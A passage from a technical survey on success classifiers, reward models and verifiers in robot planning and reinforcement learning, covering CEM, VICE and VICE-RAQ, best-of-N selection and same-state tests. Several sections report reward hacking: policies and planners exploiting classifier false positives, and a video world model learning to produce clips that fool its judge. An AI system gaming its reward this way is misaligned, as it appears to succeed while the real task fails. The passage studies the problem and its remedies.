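A planner that looks only a short way ahead then gets no guidance from the scores. If CEM samples 300 candidates and they all score zero, it chooses the 30 elites arbitrarily, and the next round of samples is no better aimed than the first. If one random candidate in 1,000 would complete the task, the first round has about a 26% chance of containing a success. If one in 100 would, the chance is about 95%. A thresholded classifier therefore works best when the task is almost within reach, whereas the expected distance for marked points also gives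 guidance from farther away.

Removing the threshold brings back small differences between poor candidates, but these may reflect lighting or blur rather than progress. Some systems use the logarithm of the probability as the score, including *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots in the real world. The logarithm turns the difference between 0.001 and 0.0001 into 2.3. This can help reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward. It makes no difference to CEM if the planner scores only the last image, because the candidates stay in the same order.

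### Combining a distance with a classifier

A planner can use a distance to approach the goal and a classifier to confirm that it has arrived:

cost = D − λ·score

D is the distance to a goal image, and λ is the weight given to a confirmed success. Far from the goal, every candidate has a score of zero, so the planner ranks them by D. When a candidate passes the threshold τ, its cost drops by at least λτ.

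In the plate example, the candidate that satisfied the user was 40 steps from the goal picture and the one that failed was 15 steps away. Suppose the classifier gives the first a score of 0.9 and the second zero. The planner then chooses the first if 40 − 0.9λ is less than 15, which requires λ above about 28. A large λ makes a high classifier score outweigh almost any difference in distance, even when the score is a false positive.

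The objective for RoboDesk in the VP² benchmark has this form, with pixel error as the distance, although its classifier score has no threshold. The combination still leaves some of the distance's bias, because D steers the robot towards the picture until some candidate reaches success within the planning horizon. By then, the robot may already have started pushing the plate back.

*Robometer* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for reinforcement learning. Its model predicts a reward between 0 and 1 from video of the robot and also detects success, which ends the attempt. The method subtracts 1 from the predicted reward at each step before success, so the total for that step is between −1 and 0. The policy can receive a positive reward only when the model detects success, so it can't increase its total by hovering just short of the goal, however high the predicted reward is there.

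In two-stage tasks, the first stage has a penalty of 2 per step, so each step is worth at most −1. Detecting success moves the robot to the second stage, much as in Xie and colleagues' chain, but the predicted reward also guides the robot within each stage.

Clutter remains a problem for these larger models. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward's model often gave the highest score when the robot handled the wrong object. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training a policy on such rewards increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

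### When the image doesn't show whether the task is done

More examples won't help if success and failure look identical. If half of all lids that look closed are loose, even the best classifier can only give each one a 0.5 probability of being closed. A gripper holding a cup just above the table may also look the same from overhead as one that has already put the cup down.

More cameras can resolve some of these cases. Luo and colleagues used two cameras on the robot's wrist for routing a cable into a clip, and one wrist camera and one side camera for moving an object between bins. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains policies inside a world model, gives its classifiers synchronized images from the robot's head and both wrists.

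Other sensors can sometimes replace the classifier. Luo and colleagues used the gripper's position to judge whether their robot had inserted a component into a circuit board, assuming that the component didn't move in the grip. An image classifier would have had to detect an error of less than a millimetre.

A planner can use an extra camera or sensor to compare candidate actions only if its world model predicts the readings. Otherwise, it can check the readings only after the robot has acted. For example, a force sensor could show that a lid is loose and prompt another attempt, but it couldn't help the planner choose the first one.

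### Per-task classifiers in current practice

Xie and colleagues' method still needs labelled failures for the meta-training tasks. They acknowledge that meta-training is unlikely to help when a new task shares no visual structure with the old ones. For example, a classifier trained on arrangements of objects has little basis for judging whether a cable is in its clip, so someone would have to collect and label attempts at that kind of task.

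Several recent systems train a separate classifier for each task despite this drawback. Most train policies, but a planner with a world model that predicts images could use the same classifiers. Luo and colleagues used classifiers trained on successes and failures as rewards for cable routing and for moving an object between bins. The robot learned cable routing in 31 minutes. It learned to move the object and put it back in 105 minutes. In tests, it succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. However, the classifiers had little variation to handle, because the robot worked in one place with a fixed set of objects.

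*PAKT* (2026) follows the same approach for four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a computer memory module. It trains a separate classifier for each one because success looks very different from task to task. Each classifier adds a small trainable part to a frozen, pretrained image network and takes images from the wrist cameras as input. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the predicted probability of success is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

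*WoVR+* describes a way to get many labels with little work. An annotator marks when success first occurs in each successful recording. All frames from that point on count as successes, while earlier frames and every frame of a failed recording count as failures. This produces many near misses, since the frames just before success often look almost the same as those just after it. During training, the program draws more often from whichever class has fewer frames, so that the classifier doesn't learn to always predict failure.

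The classifier in *WoVR+* judges each moment without using earlier ones, and once it detects success the reward stays on. Even a low false-positive rate can therefore cause many failed attempts to be rewarded. If each frame of a failed attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of a false positive, an attempt of 200 frames would have a 63% chance of at least one. The real chance would be lower at the same error rate because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors.

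When labelled failures are too difficult to collect, some researchers use a general vision-language model, which relates images to text. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) gives the model 20 frames of each attempt and a description of the task, asks five times whether the attempt succeeded, and takes the majority answer. *TOPReward* (2026) also detects success without training on success labels. These methods need no new classifier for each task, but the description must specify what counts as success, and the frames must show whether the robot achieved it.

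## When the planner or policy fools the classifier

A test set measures how well a success classifier judges images collected in advance. A planner generates its own candidates and keeps the ones that score highest, so it selects the classifier's false positives along with the real successes. A policy trained on the classifier's output does much the same over thousands of attempts. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work as an objective.

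### Accurate overall, wrong about most accepted plans

Suppose a planner samples 300 candidates and 1% of them would complete the task. The classifier accepts 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures.

| | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 3 | 2.7 |
| Would fail | 297 | 5.9 |
| Total | 300 | 8.6 |

The classifier judges about 98% of the planner's candidates correctly, yet only 31% of those it accepts would succeed, because failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1. A classifier that rejected every candidate would be 99% accurate. With the same error rates on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, 98% of the images the classifier accepts would be real successes. For 90% of the planner's accepted candidates to succeed, it would have to accept no more than about 0.1% of failures.

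Further rounds of search can make this worse. CEM moves its samples towards the accepted candidates, and here failures outnumber successes among them by more than two to one. Once CEM samples near a failure that the classifier accepts, the 2% rate no longer applies, because the classifier will often accept small variations on that failure too. The scores also don't show when the robot can't do a task. If all 300 candidates would fail and the classifier's errors are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that the classifier will accept at least one.

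Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how far search can go wrong in this way. Their planner used MPPI, and its objective was a network trained on choices between pairs of clips instead of labels of success and failure. In the main tests it planned with an exact simulator, so prediction errors could not affect the results. In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, and the search started from the plans of an imitation policy that opened it in all ten of its runs. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips blind and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. With a network trained on these choices, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs at the gentlest search setting, but in none of 20 when it searched much harder, which puts more weight on the top-scoring candidates.

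More labels solved the problem on the drawer task, where harder search with 2,000 synthetic labels raised the true return from 899 to 948. On a plate-sliding task with the same number of labels, harder search cut the true return from 977 to 319.

Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on the damage. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the candidates at one planning step. If the planner spreads its choice evenly over the best k of N candidates, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

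σ√(N/k − 1)

This is 3σ when the planner keeps 30 elites out of 300 candidates, and about 17σ when it keeps only the best one. Test accuracy doesn't measure σ, because the test images aren't the planner's own candidates.

The safest remedy tested was to limit the search according to an estimate of σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals. This kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so it prevented most of the loss, but the search did not improve on the imitation policy. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most.

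### Real states and predicted images

A policy that learns by acting in the world receives only real images, but it can still exploit the classifier by finding states that look successful, such as holding the cup in the air so that it appears in front of the plate in the camera image.

A planner can choose such states too, and it also depends on the world model. The predicted image may show the cup standing in front of the plate when the push would knock it over. The classifier then classifies the image correctly, but the plan still fails. More labelled photographs would improve the classifier but would not fix the world model's error.

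### VICE: treating the robot's own states as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addressed exploitation of the classifier by policies that learn from experience. Its method, VICE, treats success as an event that either happens or doesn't at each step. The reward at step t is the log-probability of success given the state and action, log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ), where eₜ = 1 means the event happens at that step.

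The user also chooses when the event should happen. An ALL query requires it at every step, which suits a task like balancing, while an ANY query requires it at least once, which suits a task like placing a cup. Suppose one route hovers near the goal, with a success probability of 0.5 at each of three steps, and another goes straight there, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. ALL multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.125 for hovering and 0.0001 for the direct route. ANY takes one minus the probability that the event never happens, giving 0.875 and 0.990. In a test with hand-written probabilities, a simulated runner came within 0.97 of its target at its closest when trained with ANY, compared with 2.01 when trained with ALL, although the average distances were almost equal.

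For most tasks, nobody can write these probabilities down, so VICE learns them from examples of success:

1. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish the user's success examples from the visited states, which all count as failures.
3. Use the classifier's output as the reward for improving the policy.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

If the policy finds an arm pose that scores well without completing the task, it will visit that pose often. The pose then appears among the failures in the next round, and its score drops. This resembles a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. Here the policy is the generator and the classifier is the discriminator, so the policy can keep scoring well only by reaching states that look like the user's examples.

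The classifier has a particular form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here p is the learned part and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a|s) because D/(1 − D) equals p/π. The first term rewards states that look successful, and the second encourages the policy to keep its actions varied.

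Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from a random policy. They also trained policies on the true success signal. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs with the ANY query, where lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
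| Four-legged robot | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended farther from its goal, on average, than the 3 metres at which it started. In the maze, the difference between VICE and the fixed classifier is within the variation between runs. On the pushing task, VICE did better than the true signal, which gives no reward until the object reaches the goal region. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned probabilities, which also reward partial progress.

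### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

VICE used hundreds to thousands of success examples in these tests. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) say in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that it also needs millions of steps of experience. They adapted it to learn from stored experience and to occasionally ask a person questions, called *active queries*.

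At regular intervals, the robot shows the person one image from its recent experience and asks whether it shows success. Singh and colleagues chose the image with the highest predicted probability of success among those collected since the last question. False positives are among the images that the classifier rates as successes, and the policy is trying to reach such images. Singh and colleagues found that choosing images about which the classifier was unsure didn't work very well.

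In the earlier planning example, a candidate picked at random has about a 2% chance of being a false positive, but one picked from those the classifier accepts has a 69% chance.

If the person answers yes, the algorithm adds the image to the success examples. If they answer no, nothing needs to change, because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure. Singh and colleagues call the combination VICE-RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries.

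They tested it on a real Sawyer arm that received only camera images. The user supplied 80 success images per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Queries alone | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
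| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person labelled less than half a percent of the steps the robot took. The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one, which it could not have done with a single goal image.

Ten trials are too few to reliably distinguish a 100% success rate from 80%, but the fixed classifier failed on all 30 trials and VICE-RAQ succeeded on all 30. VICE-RAQ was also best or tied for best on all three tasks in simulation, with ten success images per task and five training runs per method.

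A planner could use the same rule for choosing questions, but the person would have to see what happened after the robot carried out the plan. If they saw only the predicted image, they would label a wrong prediction of success as a success.

### What the cure costs

Counting every visited state as a failure is a mistake whenever the policy succeeds. Suppose an ordinary classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states, and a share q of the visited states are real successes that look just like the examples. The best probability it can give such an image is

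1 / (1 + q)

This is 1 when the policy never succeeds, 0.67 when half the visited states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. A threshold of 0.85, like the one in *PAKT*, would reject every success once q exceeded about 18%.

In this idealised case, the ranking stays correct because real failures still score near zero. It may not stay correct if the classifier can distinguish the user's photographs from the robot's own images, for example by the lighting. The classifier could then label all the robot's successes as failures without making any training errors.

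In theory, the form of VICE's classifier should prevent this fading, because the learned part converges to the probability of success, but in practice training may not converge. The questions in VICE-RAQ also help, since they add the robot's own successes to the examples.

Another problem is instability, because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. A state that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn a low one now, so VICE-RAQ recomputes the rewards of stored experience with the current classifier. In simulated tests, Singh and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs when they used VICE or active queries alone. On a door-opening task, both methods succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ's results varied much less by the end of training.

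A classifier that separates success images from failure images too sharply is also a problem, because it doesn't reward the policy for partial progress. Singh and colleagues softened the boundary with *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, so an image that is 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7. The classifier learns to change its output gradually, which gives the policy more guidance.

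Some tasks don't need any of this. Fixed classifiers were enough for Luo and colleagues' robot, which met little variation.

### Successes and false positives can rise together

Many newer systems use a general visual judge and leave it unchanged during training, so nothing corrects its false positives. *CriticHack* measured the effect on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Opening the upper drawer instead counted as a wrong-object failure. The table shows the change in each outcome after training, in percentage points.

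| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer looks successful if only the success rate is tracked. Robometer also did well on the usual accuracy check before training, ranking a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it ranked a random success above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time. Wrong-object failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

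According to the paper, training favours any outcome that scores better than the outcomes it can replace. If training penalises straying from the initial policy, each outcome's frequency under the best policy is proportional to its initial frequency times exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's score and β is the weight of the penalty.

The initial policy opened the right drawer 17% of the time, opened the wrong one 14% of the time and failed in other ways 69% of the time. Suppose that opening either drawer scores 0.6, other failures score 0.1 and β is 0.5. The frequencies then become 30%, 25% and 45%, so the policy opens both the right and the wrong drawer more often and fails in other ways less often.

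The effect also appeared on a real arm. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% after training on true completion. The paper's fix is to re-render each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't mention returned to its starting pose, then score the new images, so that opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this change, the wrong-drawer rate on the real arm was 10.8%.

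*CriticHack*'s policies became more successful, but this does not always happen. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's rewards collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

### Predictions that only look successful

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how often predicted video shows success when the real attempt fails. World models predicted the results of 240 action sequences from four robot policies, on three simulated two-armed tasks. People judged the predicted videos, so an automatic judge couldn't have caused the errors. The baseline world model often showed completed tasks after failed grasps. A line fitted to its results gives a predicted success rate of 8.7% for a policy whose real success rate is zero.

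At that rate, even a perfect judge would accept about 26 of the 297 failures in the earlier example along with the three successes, so only about 10% of the accepted candidates would succeed. This is a rough guide, because random candidates may produce different errors than a policy's actions do. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

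*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) gives its judge a list of errors to penalize in predicted videos. The gripper may move an object without quite touching it, the object may keep moving towards the goal after the gripper has withdrawn, or the finished scene may appear after a sudden jump between frames.

The classifier can also wrongly score predicted images because they differ from its training data. Wu and colleagues describe this problem in the VP² benchmark, where the success classifier gave high scores to some poor-quality predictions and to some predictions of plans unlikely to succeed. Since the planner's cost function gives the classifier far more weight than pixel error, one false positive can easily decide which plan the robot carries out.

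Wu and colleagues regard the classifier as a general weakness of the benchmark. They also cite as evidence that iVideoGPT beat the exact simulator on one task, pressing the red button. This evidence is weak, because the margin was only about two points and iVideoGPT's runs varied by more than three. The examples show that the classifier can be wrong about predicted frames, but not how much this lowered success.

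*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of prediction errors by planning with a simulator and deliberately adding errors to it. A policy proposed several short action sequences, and the robot executed the one with the best predicted score for progress and safety. For 60 simulated cases, the table compares executing a single proposal with choosing among 75.

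| Predictions | Candidates | Completed safely | Violated a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

More candidates still helped slightly on average, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. The search also found more unsafe actions that were predicted to be safe. In a test on saved decisions with noisy object positions, Khattar and colleagues selected only from candidates with no predicted violations. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A filter that uses the same predictions can't remove these choices.

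Choosing randomly among candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped somewhat. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. However, no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems. It defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, though a weaker guarantee holds over a sufficiently short horizon.

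A world model can also learn to fool a judge if it is trained on the judge's scores. In *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), a video model trained this way produced videos that scored well without showing the task completed.

### When a judge of predicted video still helps

In *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a policy proposed candidate actions and an unchanged vision-language model chose among their predicted outcomes. The paper reports average success of 63.8% on five simulated tasks, 20.6 percentage points higher than with a single proposal.

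Single proposals therefore succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 1% of the random candidates in the earlier example. At that success rate, if a judge accepts 90% of successes and 2% of failures, about 97% of the candidates it accepts would succeed. To be as reliable when only 1% of candidates would succeed, it would have to accept fewer than three in every 10,000 failures. Starting from a policy's proposals can make a fairly inaccurate judge useful.

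Better predictions also help. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained robot policies on predicted video with a vision-language model as the judge. On one set of tasks, with the same judge throughout, the least realistic world model gave a gain of 0.8%, while two versions adapted to the tasks gave 13.8% and 33.4%.

The world model also needs examples of failure. *World-Env* (2025) found that a model trained only on successful demonstrations was bad at predicting the results of poor actions, so it added recordings of failures to the model's training data. It also reports that using off-the-shelf vision-language models as judges helped only a little and could make learning worse on complex tasks.

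*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) goes further and trains the world model on the new policy's attempts after each round of policy training. The model predicts success along with the images, and its training data includes attempts that almost succeed. As in VICE, the policy's mistakes show where the reward needs correcting, but each correction requires new attempts outside the world model.

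## Testing whether a score picks the predicted future that succeeds

A robot's success rate is a poor test of its score. If every candidate would have worked, any score leads to success, and if none would have, no score can help. A more direct test holds the state fixed and compares what the candidates actually lead to:

1. Stop the robot at some point in a simulated attempt and save the state.
2. Sample several action sequences, each with its predicted future, and score them.
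3. Restore the saved state, carry out one of the sequences, and let the robot's usual policy finish the attempt. Repeat this for every sequence.
4. Compare the success rate of the top-scoring sequence with that of a random choice and that of the best choice available.

If S is the success rate of each choice, the score recovers this share of the possible gain:

(S_score − S_random) / (S_best − S_random)

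The share is 0 if the score does no better than chance and 1 if it picks a successful candidate whenever there is one. Unlike the rank correlations used earlier for latent costs, the share depends only on the candidate the robot would carry out.

### The same-state test

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran this test by comparing different scores on a single model, Cosmos Policy. Cosmos Policy is a *world action model*, which generates a sequence of actions together with a prediction of what the camera will see afterwards. The planner samples a few of these pairs and picks the one with the best score, without CEM's repeated rounds. VP², by contrast, kept the score fixed and compared video models.

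The test used four tasks in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen: opening a door, closing a door, moving an object from the counter to the sink, and turning off a stove. The researchers saved the first four states at which the robot planned in each of three attempts per task, giving 48 states with 16 candidates each. The robot executed the first 16 of each candidate's 32 actions, and then the same policy finished the attempt with the same series of random seeds.

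A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time and the best available choice 79.2%. The whole gap came from six states, where only 17 of the 96 candidates succeeded. At the other 42, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed, so the score made no difference.

Yuan and colleagues tested three scores on these candidates. The first was the model's *learned value*, an estimate of future reward that it outputs with each candidate. The second was the structural similarity (SSIM) between the current camera image and the predicted one, which is highest when little changes. The third was the probability a vision-language model gave to "yes" when shown both images and asked whether the task was more complete in the predicted one.

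They then repeated the test with 64 new states, each from a different attempt, spread over early, middle and late stages. This time the robot executed all 32 actions before planning again, which made the comparison fairer because the predicted image shows the scene after 32 actions, not 16. The table gives success rates for both tests.

| Choice among 16 candidates | 48 early states, 16 actions | 64 states, 32 actions |
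|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Learned value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity to current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language progress score | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Best available | 79.2% | 59.4% |

In the first test, no score beat a random choice. At the six mixed states, learned value and the progress score never picked a success, and similarity picked one. A random choice would pick 1.06 successes on average, so the scores weren't reliably worse than chance. Five of the six states came from the stove task, and four of those five came from a single attempt. When one attempt is left out at a time, the possible gain ranges from 4.0 to 11.2 percentage points.

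In the second test, 13 states had both successful and failed outcomes, and learned value recovered 15% of the possible gain. Even this gain may be due to chance. One state had a tie for the highest value, and breaking that tie at random lowers the success rate from 51.6% to 50.3%.

### The same scores in control of the robot

Yuan and colleagues also tested each score over whole attempts, on 24 tasks with at least 50 attempts per task. At every decision, the planner used the score to choose among four candidates. With a single candidate and no score, the robot succeeded 65.9% of the time. Choosing by learned value raised this to 66.8%, and choosing by a measure of how steady the background stays raised it to 66.7%. The uncertainty range for both gains is about −1.5 to +3.2 percentage points.

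The other measures of visual quality and motion gave between 64.7% and 66.1%. A score for physical plausibility gave 64.3%, and four vision-language scores gave between 64.7% and 65.6%. None of these results differs clearly from the result with no score.

Two of the vision-language scores were numerical ratings. One gave all four candidates the same rating in 60.4% of decisions, and the other did so in 79.1%. When the ratings tied, the planner took the first candidate, as it would have done without a score. Some ties may have come from failed responses, which the software could record as zeros.

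The set-up also put scores designed for video at a disadvantage. Cosmos Policy predicts the scene at one future moment, so the input to these scores was either copies of a single image or several near-identical images. These scores might do better on a real sequence of frames.

Small gains are hard to detect. At a success rate of 66%, an experiment needs about 35,000 independent attempts per score for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues ran 1,200 for most scores, which is a large experiment for this field.

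### What a better classifier can improve

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three conditions for a score to help. The candidates must differ in outcome, the predictions must show that difference, and the score must rank the candidates correctly.

Suppose the robot has to push a cup in front of a plate and has 16 candidate pushes. If all 16 would knock the cup over, the candidates don't differ in outcome. If one would leave it standing but the world model predicts a standing cup for all 16, the predictions don't show the difference. If the predictions show 15 fallen cups and one standing, but the score ranks a fallen cup first, the ranking is wrong.

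A better classifier can improve only the ranking, and it would have changed nothing at 42 of the 48 states in the first test. It cannot recover a difference that is missing from the predicted images, though training it on predicted images may help it detect a faint difference. Making the outcomes differ requires better proposals, and making the difference visible requires a better world model or another camera.

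More varied movements don't necessarily lead to more varied outcomes. Yuan and colleagues picked sets of four candidates whose actions were as far apart as possible. This increased the spread of the actions by about a third, but the success rate of the best candidate in each set stayed at 72.9%.

They couldn't determine whether the predictions failed to show the missed successes or the score ranked them wrongly, because they hadn't saved the real images that followed each candidate. They also didn't test a classifier trained on examples of success for these tasks, so such a classifier might do better.

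### Luck after the choice

The "best available" figure is also flawed, because Yuan and colleagues ran each candidate only once. The policy samples its later actions at random, so a candidate may look best only because those actions happened to work.

As an extreme case, suppose all 16 candidates are equally good and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. No score could improve on the 20% success rate of a random pick, even though at least one of the 16 attempts would succeed 97% of the time, a difference of 77 points.

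In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running each candidate several times. They used some of the runs to choose the best candidate and measured its success on a run they hadn't used. Using the earlier study's model and simulator, they first reproduced its gap between a random choice (46.1% success) and the best one (58.3%). When they repeated the runs, the single-run method showed a possible gain of 10.2 points, but choosing on three runs and testing on a fourth gained only 0.9.

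Three runs are a noisy basis for choosing, so 0.9 is probably an underestimate. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered object layouts and robot starting positions, they used 17 runs per candidate. The real possible gain was between 24% and 52% of the single-run figure for Cosmos Policy, and between about a third and two thirds for two other world action models. Some of the gap that Yuan and colleagues' scores failed to close was therefore not a real possible gain.

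One reason is that the candidates were almost identical. After 16 steps in Robocasa, the gripper positions they led to differed by a median of 0.15 to 0.35 cm. Gao and colleagues created more distinct alternatives by shifting the policy's planned movement by roughly 2 to 10 cm in one of six directions. Choosing well among these raised the success rate by 4.5 to 16 points over the policy's own plan, and most of that gain remained on fresh runs. A bad choice could do worse than the policy's own plan, since the largest shifts succeeded 7 to 14 points less often on average.

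### Good at judging states, poor at comparing actions

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the predictions or the ranking were at fault, a question the earlier study left open. They trained one linear read-out to rank candidates from the model's internal representation of the predicted future, and another to rank them from its representation of the real future. The average rank correlation with actual success over eleven conditions in Robocasa was 0.19 for the read-out from predicted futures, 0.15 for the read-out from real ones, and 0.01 for the model's own learned value.

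The predictions therefore carried about as much usable information as the real images, but the learned value did not use it. Both correlations are low, however, and the read-out had access to the model's internal features. A classifier given only the decoded image might extract less information.

After extra training on the policy's own attempts, the learned value did rank a state that led to success above one that led to failure nearly 90% of the time. But it had learned mostly from differences between states, such as whether the robot had already grasped the object. Two candidates that start from the same state have those features in common and differ only in what the next movement does.

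Gao and colleagues then trained a selector on the outcomes of about 30,000 simulated runs, many of which were alternative runs from the same state. One part of the selector predicts whether the policy's own plan will fail. If it predicts success, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. Otherwise, the other part ranks twelve shifted versions of the plan by their predicted futures.

This raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on new episodes of the training tasks, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks the selector had never seen. Gao and colleagues had specified both tests before collecting the data, and the uncertainty range for each improvement excludes zero. The ranking mattered, because choosing a shift at random whenever the selector predicted failure lowered success by 1.9 points per decision, while choosing by the ranking raised it by 2.0.

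It's less clear that predicting the future was necessary. On the training tasks, a ranking based only on the current state and the direction of the shift did nearly as well, with an estimated gain of 1.9 points compared with 2.5 for the ranking that used predicted futures.

### Verifiers and value functions that improved a policy

Other systems have larger reported gains from choosing among a policy's proposals, though under different conditions. A *verifier* is a learned model that scores proposals before the robot acts.

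In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) used a value function called V-GPS. It estimates future reward from the current image, an instruction and a proposed action, without predicting images. They trained it with a form of Q-learning on about 175,000 demonstrations from two kinds of robot, treating the last three steps of each demonstration as success. The training lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data, so that the function is less likely to overrate them.

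On a real arm, V-GPS raised a general-purpose policy's average success rate over six tasks from 24% to 44%. The policy often let go of objects too early or too late. It tended to drop the mushroom early when putting it on a cloth, and V-GPS raised success on that task from 35% to 70%. In simulation, average success rose for all five policies tested, but mostly by a few points. One policy improved from 27% to 34%, with most of the gain coming from a single task, putting an aubergine in a basket.

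The starting policy's success rate explains part of the contrast with Cosmos Policy. A policy that fails three times out of four leaves more room for improvement, especially if the actions it proposes at the critical moment include both opening and closing the gripper. But Nakamoto and colleagues compared whole attempts and didn't test the alternative actions from the same state, so their results don't show how much of the possible gain V-GPS achieved.

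FOREWARN, introduced in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), is closer to planning by visual prediction. A policy proposes several plans, and a latent world model predicts the outcome of each. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model to describe the predicted latents in words and then choose the plan that best fits the user's request. When asked to serve a guest a cup of water, this model can reject a plan that puts the gripper inside the cup.

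They report an improvement of over 30% over the policy alone, and of about 40% over vision-language methods that don't separate prediction from judgement. It helps that the policy proposes clearly different grasps, such as by the handle or by the rim, so the outcomes differ in ways that words can describe. It also helps that the world model learned from the policy's failures as well as its successes, so it could predict when a grasp would turn out badly.

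Several verifiers from 2026 use other signals. *World-Coherent Decoding*, by Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), ranks candidates by how plausible the predicted video is under the model that generated it and how stable the action generation was. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) gives an example in which a yogurt moves a long way in the prediction but hardly moves in reality. Its method infers the robot's motion from the predicted images, checks whether that motion matches the proposed actions, and also scores task progress. The motion check can detect some bad predictions that a success classifier would accept, because the classifier doesn't check whether the actions could have produced the image.

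Some verifiers, like V-GPS, don't use a predicted image. *DiVeR* (2026) scores actions from the current state. *E-TTS* (2026) trains its verifier on pairs of actions labelled by which is closer to an expert's. These labels don't measure success, since a different grasp may work just as well and a nearly identical one may slip. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, describes a verifier that only monitors the plan the policy has already chosen and predicts whether it will fail, without comparing candidates.

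### General-purpose reward models

*Robometer* and RoboReward, described earlier, are general-purpose *reward models*, which score robot videos against a task description. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. The videos include genuine failures, and annotators marked which parts of the task were complete at each moment.

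The table gives three measures for some of the evaluators. VLAC-Cut is a reward model trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general vision-language model. "Final result" is the rank agreement between an evaluator's final scores and how complete the tasks actually were. "Elapsed time" is the correlation between the score and elapsed time during successful attempts, a common test of reward models. "Setbacks" is an F1 score, which is high only if the evaluator detects most losses of progress and raises few false alarms. All three have a maximum of 1.

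| Evaluator | Final result | Elapsed time | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.473 | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.314 | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward | 0.081 | 0.379 | 0.182 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.261 | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.695 | 0.898 | 0.366 |
| A clock | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

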